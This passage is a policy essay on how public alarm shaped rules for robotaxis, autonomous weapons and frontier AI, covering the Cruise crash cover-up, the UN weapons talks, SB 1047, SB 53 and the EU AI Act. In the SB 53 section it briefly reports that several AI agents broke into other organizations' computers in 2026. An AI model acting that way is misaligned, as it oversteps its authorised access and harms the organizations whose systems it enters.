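People worried about driverless cars and autonomous weapons years before Jacob Coxon resigned, so there has been time to see how officials responded. In San Francisco, residents and firefighters complained to a city government that had no power over the cars. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took their case to talks in Geneva, where any one government can block a decision.

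### San Francisco's objections

Two state bodies decide whether a robotaxi company may operate in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities license ordinary taxis, but the commission treats robotaxis more like limousines, which it licenses itself. When Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began offering rides in San Francisco, the city could not refuse them or limit the number of cars.

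The city could file comments, and its agencies filed many. They described cars that stopped in traffic, held up buses and drove into emergency scenes. Their examples included the 55 incidents with firefighters that Angwin wrote about. The agencies asked the commission to let the companies expand in steps and to collect more data on stalled cars. Some residents took more direct action. In July 2023, activists publicized that a traffic cone on the hood would immobilize a robotaxi.

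On August 10, 2023, the commission heard more than six hours of public comment. Blind people told the commissioners what it meant to get a ride without depending on a driver's goodwill, while taxi drivers and city officials spoke against the companies. The commissioners voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. One of the three who voted yes, John Reynolds, had been a lawyer for Cruise before Governor Newsom appointed him. The dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted more information about the cars' trouble with emergency crews before deciding.

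The hearing let people with different interests explain their reasons in public, so it was arguably a form of deliberation. But San Francisco residents had not elected the commissioners, and the city's elected officials could only testify like everyone else.

The next day about ten Cruise cars stalled and blocked streets in the North Beach neighborhood. A week after the vote, another Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the department's investigation, and Cruise agreed. The department obtained in days a limit that the city had sought for months, though it is impossible to say how much the city's complaints had made the department readier to act.

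### The Cruise collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in downtown San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the following day. A law firm the company later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in several meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. They told journalists about the human driver but left out what the Cruise car did after it stopped.

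The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, recalled 950 cars to change their software and lost its chief executive. In 2024 it paid $112,500 to settle with the state commission, $1.5 million to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business that December.

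The state penalized the company that had the crash and hid part of it, rather than banning every driverless car as a critic of alarm might expect. Waymo kept its permits, continued operating on the same streets, and won approval in March 2024 to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula.

Concealing the dragging probably hurt Cruise more than the injury did. A human driver had caused the first impact, and Cruise could fix the software. But regulators rely on companies for nearly everything they know about such a crash, because the company owns the cameras and the logs. NHTSA had required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving, and Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. Other companies could see from the penalties that an incomplete report might hurt them more than the crash itself. But in 2025 NHTSA loosened the requirement, so companies no longer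 have to report some minor crashes.

### What preemption did to local concern

Preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules, did little to reduce local concern in San Francisco. The city sued the state commission in December 2023 over its approval of Waymo's expansion. In February 2024, a crowd in Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo. State Senator Dave Cortese introduced a bill that year to let cities regulate robotaxis, but withdrew it after an Assembly committee moved to take out the local powers.

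In October 2025 a Waymo ran over KitKat, a cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. That December a power failure put out traffic lights across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections. City officials could again do little more than complain.

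A 2024 state law, which took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously, officers had no driver to ticket. The law also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct them away within two minutes. The law addresses much of what the fire department had complained about three years before it took effect.

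There is a reasonable case for preempting city rules on driverless cars. California has more than 480 cities, and a car that crosses a dozen of them on one trip can't follow a dozen different safety standards. Small cities also lack engineers who could evaluate the software. But these reasons don't justify denying cities any say over where robotaxis stop or how they behave around a fire, which firefighters understand better than a utilities commission does.

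In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from setting their own performance standards for automated vehicles. A similar bill was pending in the Senate in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Several senators had already objected that the bill did too little for safety, and the full Senate never voted on it. Alarm about Herzberg's death may have helped states keep the power that California used against Cruise five years later.

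### New York's reversal

New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so companies cannot offer driverless rides until the legislature changes the law. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed allowing a limited commercial service outside New York City. She dropped the plan the next month, and her office said it did not have enough support in the legislature.

Drivers' groups had campaigned against the proposal. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance represents many drivers who went deep into debt to buy the medallions that allow them to operate a cab, then lost much of their income to Uber. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, also opposed the proposal. Although the proposal left out New York City, these drivers had a stake in it because they expected it to be a first step toward the city.

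A good crash record would not protect these drivers' income. They had a lot to lose and a clear idea of who would take it, and Olson expected such groups to organize well. People who might one day avoid an injury because a robotaxi replaced a careless driver didn't know they would be the ones to benefit, and they had no organization.

Taxi drivers opposed the companies in San Francisco too, and lost. They were at least as worried as the New Yorkers, but California let the cars operate unless an appointed official stopped them, while New York required elected legislators to agree first. New York therefore gave affected people more influence, at least those who had organized. But it produced little deliberation, because the governor withdrew the plan before the legislature had to weigh the jobs against the injuries in a public vote.

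### Fear and the crash record

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 85% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 92% fewer |
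| Cyclist injured | 82% fewer |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% fewer |

The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but the journal's reviewers checked the paper and the crash reports are public. The data on human drivers is a harder problem, because people often fail to report minor crashes and the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, which usually reach the police.

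Abdel-Aty and Ding, who do not work for the industry, published a less favorable comparison in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They matched about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. Automation looked safer in most conditions, but the odds of a crash were about five times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk and twice as high during turns. Because the data combined many companies and systems, the result is weak evidence about Waymo in particular, but it is a good reason not to apply Waymo's figures to other companies' cars.

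Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's fatality rate with that of human drivers. In the United States, about 1.26 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the national average, that distance would produce 1.6 deaths, so one death more or less would greatly change the comparison.

In a 2025 survey by AAA, the motorists' association, 61 percent of American drivers still said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13 percent said they would trust one. If they were thinking of a Waymo, most of them feared something that injures people much less often than human drivers do, which looks like the neglect of probability that Sunstein described. But they may have been thinking of a Cruise or a Tesla.

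AAA's earlier results don't fit the idea that a shocking crash drives opinion. The share of drivers afraid of driverless cars rose from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in early 2023, several months before the Cruise collision. It was 66 percent in early 2024, a few months after the collision. Opinion changed much more in San Francisco, where people see the cars daily. GrowSF, a local political group that supports robotaxis, found that voter support for them rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025.

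ITIF could fairly cite this as an example of people fearing a technology less as it becomes familiar. San Franciscans could get used to the cars because the state overruled their city. But the state had also taken Cruise, the company they had most reason to distrust, off the road, and nobody knows whether support would have grown as much if Cruise had stayed.

The crash figures also leave out much of what the city objected to. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for two minutes may contribute to a death without touching anyone, but it won't appear in a table of collisions. The figures also omit drivers' incomes. Stilgoe and Cohen's objection to treating people only as users applies here, because someone can accept that a Waymo is a safe ride and still dispute what a fleet of them should be allowed to do to a city.

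### The campaign against killer robots

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, before any army was known to have used the weapons they wanted to ban. The campaign got governments' attention, and within a year the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, had agreed to discuss the subject. They held their first talks in Geneva in May 2014.

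The wider public heard more about autonomous weapons in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against them. Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes this as the moment the institute "broke into the public consciousness." Two years later the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with a small explosive charge. The victims include politicians and students. Russell showed the film at the Geneva talks in November 2017, and millions of people watched it online.

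Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that the film's scenario was unlikely because it required governments to mass-produce the tiny drones and let terrorists get them, while nobody developed a defense. He also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists. Russell and three colleagues answered that the components already existed and that cheap weapons that need no operator could kill on a large scale. The film at least gave governments a specific scenario to argue about, which a general warning about AI does not.

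The campaign commissioned two polls from the research company Ipsos, one before *Slaughterbots* came out and one after. Amnesty International USA reports that 56 percent of people in 23 countries opposed autonomous weapons in January 2017 and 61 percent of people in 26 countries did in 2018. Amnesty treats this as growing opposition, but adding three countries can change the average without anyone changing their mind. Even if the whole rise was real, most opponents already held their view before the film came out.

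Opponents also had reasons besides fear of being hunted by drones. In the second poll, two-thirds of them worried that the weapons would cross a moral line, and 54 percent worried that nobody would be accountable for what the weapons did. According to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition to killer robots* (2019), men and women were about equally opposed, and opposition was strongest in Turkey, at 78 percent. Majorities also opposed the weapons in several countries that develop them, including China, Russia and the United States.

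### How firm the opposition is

These polls matter to lawyers because of the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war dating from 1899. Where no treaty covers a situation, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the dictates of the public conscience." Millar and Moon point out in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that this allows the public a say about new weapons. If most people are revolted by the idea of a machine that decides to kill, campaigners can argue that such a weapon is already unlawful.

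Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested that claim with a national survey. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013), 26 percent supported the weapons and about twice as many opposed them. Opposition was stronger among people with military experience and strongest among active-duty troops. This is evidence against the idea that people are uneasy only because they are ignorant of war, although a sample of 1,000 American adults would normally include only about five active-duty troops.

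The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that people would answer differently if they heard the arguments a government would make. For *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), he ran a survey experiment on American adults. Some got a question with no context, and 48 percent of them opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, that they were no more effective, or that foreign countries or armed groups were developing them.

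People became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that others were developing them, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American forces. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that anyone can change survey answers by loading the question. Except in the version of the question that gave the weapons no advantage, people read only reasons to like them. No version mentioned that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians, though people in her own survey had raised such worries unprompted. She also distinguished opinion from conscience. Some Americans will accept torture if a question assumes it would stop a bomb, but this doesn't show they think torture is right.

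In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) answered that he had tested favorable arguments on purpose. Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and Horowitz wanted to know whether the opposition would hold. He added that most people have hardly thought about the subject, so even a neutral question measures a first reaction rather than a settled view. The answers may also reflect a dislike of weapons in general.

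Their results are compatible. Americans start out against autonomous weapons, but a government that wants them has persuasive arguments. Carpenter also mentions in reply that 50 percent were still opposed after reading the favorable arguments. If this figure and the 48 percent come from comparable questions, the arguments won over people who were unsure without changing opponents' minds. Horowitz's experiment can't show how much an alarming argument would have increased opposition, and he agreed that this was worth testing.

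Fear of an enemy seems to be one of the most effective arguments for autonomous weapons. In August 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users whether the United States should develop AI for warfare, and 30 percent said yes. When the question added that adversaries were already doing so, 45 percent said yes. So alarm about autonomous weapons can lead people to want either a treaty or the weapons themselves, depending on whose weapons they are thinking about.

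### Does science fiction do the work?

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often say that the campaign for one frightens people with images from *The Terminator*. In 2013 Carpenter checked whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons than a neutral description did, and reported on Duck of Minerva that it didn't.

She and Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and described in Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half answered it afterward. The researchers also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots."

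Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just been asked about the films. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

This is fairly good evidence that the campaign's name did not create the opposition, but weaker evidence that science fiction has no effect. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points. Young and Carpenter also did not assign people to watch the films, so fans may already have been suspicious of machines. And a question about a film is much milder than watching *Slaughterbots*. Testing the effect of *Slaughterbots* would require showing it to a random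 half of a sample.

### Votes in New York, vetoes in Geneva

In November 2018, a year after *Slaughterbots*, the countries in the Geneva talks agreed to keep talking, with no clear aim or timetable for a treaty. They decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Campaigners therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass non-binding resolutions.

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. UN records show that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and that China and Israel were among those that abstained. The United States voted in favor, which committed it to little because the resolution only asked for countries' views and a report.

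The next year's resolution went a little further. It set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The full Assembly passed it by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). The 2025 resolution, which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, asked the Geneva group to finish the elements of an agreement with a view to negotiations (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Stop Killer Robots counted 163 countries in support of another resolution in 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

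The number of supporters was close to its maximum from the start and barely changed over four years of votes. Meanwhile, the United States became less willing to support UN discussion of military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a separate resolution on that broader subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, arguing that it risked leading to global governance.

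The year 2026 was supposed to be decisive because UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set it as the deadline and the CCW was due to hold its five-yearly review conference. In August, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) appealed for binding rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes their warning that a race toward greater autonomy "is already well underway." The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that there were still almost no binding international standards specifically for such weapons.

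Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in early September on a text that defined these weapons. This was an advance, because the countries had lacked a shared definition for more than a decade, though campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That was well short of the 163 that had just backed the resolution in New York. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the weapons.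 The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Israel was also opposed.

The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement, and countries will decide only afterward whether it is binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments had settled for discussing the issue "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities."

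Both are partly right. The experts now have a working text and a deadline, which the talks lacked in 2018. But the alarm about AI that autumn and the appeals from Pope Leo XIV, Guterres and the Red Cross did not change the position of any government that mattered to the outcome.

### What separates the cases

| | Robotaxis in California | Robotaxis in New York | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
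| Harm people could see | Stalled cars, blocked fire engines, a pedestrian dragged down a street | None yet, since the service was illegal | Little, and often impossible to confirm |
| Who could decide | Two state agencies | Governor and legislature | 128 governments, each with a veto |
| Formal channel for the public | Comments at hearings | Elected legislators | None for individuals, though campaign groups can attend talks |
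| Result by late 2026 | One company suspended, the other expanding | Driverless service still illegal | Two more years of talks |

Officials' decisions depended far more on who had to agree to a change than on how alarmed the public was. New Yorkers had the least experience of driverless cars and got the firmest rule. The companies needed a majority to change it and couldn't get one. Opposition to autonomous weapons on three or four continents produced no binding rule; the campaigners in Geneva needed unanimous agreement to get one.

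Visible harm mattered where somebody had the authority to respond to it. The DMV could obtain Cruise's video, compare it with what the company had said and withdraw a permit. No regulator has that power over an army. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that was programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. Analysts still disagree about whether it ever chose a target and killed someone on its own. A drone's wreckage looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target, and only the army that launched it has the records.

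The ICRC says in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that the people who use such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike. An army could therefore kill someone unintentionally and be unable to explain afterward why the weapon struck that person, whereas Cruise at least knew what its car had done.

Campaigners can still go around the veto. Governments that wanted to ban antipersonnel landmines failed to get a ban through the CCW in 1996, so Canada invited the willing ones to negotiate separately, and they had a treaty by the end of 1997. Landmines had injured thousands of people whom journalists could photograph, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable group of victims to show. More than 160 countries joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania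 and Poland decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

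## Does alarm produce hasty law? AI legislation from 2023 to 2026

Most legislatures can pass a law by simple majority, so an alarmed legislature can act much faster than the governments in Geneva. After September 11, Congress passed the final version of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, two days after a member introduced it.

Weiss-Blatt thinks fear has produced bad AI law in the same way. Techdirt's *2024* (2024) presents the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) as cautionary tales, and adds that lawmakers who listen to doomsayers come to regret the rules they pass. Legislative records offer a way to check. If fear rushed a law through, the record should show a short debate, few changes to the text and little testimony from opponents. Mistakes made in haste also do less damage if the law is easy to revise.

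### SB 1047 in the legislature

Fear of catastrophe helped start SB 1047, but the first push came from a small, organized group rather than from frightened voters. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, describes a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it.

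The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing to train. No known model was that large. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Critical harms also included deaths or damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a person.

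FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records ten amended versions and nine votes.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 |
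| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

Opposition grew as legislators spent more time on the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear shut down the argument. But the early votes give Weiss-Blatt some support. An early committee analysis in CalMatters' *SB 1047* lists 41 supporters, many of them AI safety groups and start-ups, and only nine opponents, all business or trade associations. This is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's claim that academics and small companies were caught off guard.

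The Senate also passed a version with a serious mistake. Developers could get an exemption by showing that a model had no dangerous capabilities, but they had to show this before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers cannot test a model they have not yet trained.

The Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption in June. Its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), shows how alarm affected the people drafting the law. It quotes the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full, praises the bill as a strong framework in the face of possible human extinction, and then devotes pages to definitions. The committee noticed, for example, that the bill excused harms that would have been nearly as easy to cause without AI. If a robot stabbed several people, its maker might have escaped the law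 because the maker could have stabbed them without the robot.

The committee also doubted the bill's rule about fine-tuning (giving a finished model extra training). The original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy unless someone else's fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly a third of the computing needed for the bill to cover a model. Much less training could alter a model, so a developer could be responsible for changes someone else had made. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI said that about 200,000, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee did not solve this problem, but it arranged for a state agency to update the threshold from 2027.

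Other amendments responded to specific critics. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, feared that they would have to shut down copies on other people's computers, so the committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controls. In August Wiener dropped plans for a new regulator and for perjury charges over false safety certifications. He told KQED that an earlier round of changes was largely meant to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor, but that he would not accept amendments that made it weak.

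### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Wiener argued that the bill only required the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden (CalMatters, 2024). He also wanted to act before anyone got hurt. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," he said (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Some supporters had more ordinary worries than extinction. Devon Mathis, a Republican, said he did not want the power grid or the water system to go out (ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*).

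The bill's opponents made different arguments. OpenAI wanted Congress to handle AI safety. Mozilla and two groups that build open models wrote that the definitions were vague and the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought the bill would entrench the largest companies. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California told Governor Newsom they would support a veto because the bill risked harming the economy "with very little public safety benefit," Pluribus News reported.

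Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to what the bill targeted. He argued that it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous, and that this could give people "a false sense of security." He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

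These are real reasons, and the first is a good one. The state agency could have changed the law's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less.

It is unclear whether the veto resulted from deliberation or lobbying. The AI Now Institute, which usually complains that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms, says Newsom acted under "immense pressure" from the industry and its allies in Congress. It notes that within fifteen months, Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Lovely (2024) made the same complaint while the bill was pending, writing that AI's leaders say they want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them."

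Newsom's later conduct is better evidence of why he vetoed SB 1047 than anyone's account of the pressure on him. A year after the veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and also leaves out small models. It takes no more account of where people use a model than SB 1047 did. But it drops the duties that companies disliked most, including the limits on release and the audits. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more than Newsom admitted in his veto message. A defender of Newsom can reply that a crude threshold is tolerable for a duty to publish documents but not for one that can keep a product off the market. That position is consistent, but it differs from his argument about small models.

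### What replaced it

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The researchers published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarizes their approach as "trust but verify." They wanted companies to disclose more and report accidents, and thresholds that officials could adapt.

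Wiener then expanded SB 53 to carry out the recommendations. Until then, the bill had been about whistleblowers and a public computing center. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch."

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
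| Safety plan | Write one before training, with required contents, and publish a redacted copy | Publish a framework that explains how the company handles catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down training and the copies it controls | No duty |
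| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Accident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
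| Data centers | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum first fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

The change to accident reports may matter more. SB 1047 would have required a company to report a model that acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 also started with broader categories, but legislators narrowed several of them to events that hurt someone. Loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Several agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026, and a company could argue that it need not report such a break-in if nobody was hurt.

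SB 53 is also harder for officials to update than SB 1047 would have been. SB 1047 would have required an agency to revise the bill's computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a nine-member board. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. This is slower, but it leaves the decision with legislators, whom voters can remove.

Legislators were no more careful in finishing the calmer bill than they had been with SB 1047. Its main amendments came out on September 5, 2025, and the privacy committee heard it on September 11. The committee warned in its own analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. During the summer, legislators dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030, and by September the bill barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. SB 1047's last amendments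 came six days before the Assembly voted.

A critic of alarm can still argue that the veto allowed a year of expert advice and led to a law that more people could accept. Anthropic had told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain, and it later backed SB 53. Someone who wanted the audits would consider that year a loss. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that by autumn 2026 Newsom himself was asking officials for proposals that might include a "kill switch."

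### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors, including Alex Bores, the candidate the industry later opposed, agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

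Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It takes effect at the same time as New York's law. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for any state. California's legislators had twice written audits into a bill, but neither requirement became law.

Each of these states could read the others' laws and objections before passing its own. That partly made up for the haste in any one legislature, but it also let companies win a concession in one state and ask for it in the next.

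### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act is a poor example of a law rushed through in a panic. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and it took effect in August 2024. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano oppose using the Act as a model for California, but even they say in *Empires of Exceptionalism* that it took three years of negotiation and "much ambivalence." Weiss-Blatt quotes Gabriele Mazzini, one of its main drafters, who now thinks its reach is too broad. But much of that reach comes from the original list of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, which had little to do with fear of extinction.

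The rules for general-purpose models are a better test. Weiss-Blatt credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with getting these models into the Act. His institute did campaign for this, and by December 6, 2022, European governments had agreed to cover them. That was less than a week after ChatGPT's release and more than three months before the pause letter, so public alarm cannot have been the reason they agreed. At most, lobbyists who feared extinction succeeded while the public was paying little attention.

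The alarm of 2023 more plausibly shaped the second tier of rules, which negotiators added that year. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models and have a copyright policy. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk," and the developer must also test it, reduce its dangers and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions loss of control and models that copy themselves, which are the fears behind the extinction statement. It also mentions discrimination and disinformation, which concerned critics of that statement.

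By then, some governments already feared falling behind. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for these models and proposed that companies regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral. The opposing sides reached a deal in December, in closed talks that ran for about 36 hours over three days. Those talks are the best evidence of haste in the Act's history, but the tired negotiators faced two kinds of alarm that pushed them in opposite directions.

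The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. Other parts of the Act are harder to revise, and the first major attempt to revise them aimed to scale them back.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties protect people from the harms that matter most to critics of extinction talk, such as biased hiring software and unfair credit scores. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. Most of the duties will now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices in August 2028.

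Ojanen and colleagues describe the Omnibus as deregulation in response to "intensifying geopolitical competition." Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report that Europe's rules held back young technology companies. The AI Now Institute also cites pressure from the Trump administration, which treated European regulation as an attack on American firms, and a shift to the right in European elections. The Commission also had a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

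Competitive fear was therefore one of several causes of the amendment, but it helped produce hasty law, which is what people accuse the fear of extinction of doing. The amendment took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the Act, and the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment. The difference in speed exaggerates the difference in care, because amending a law naturally takes less time than writing it and the approaching deadline sped up the work. The amendment postponed protection against present harms and left the main duties for the most powerful models in place. Surveys found little public support for deregulation, so leaders and companies felt this fear more than voters did.

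### The attempt to stop the states

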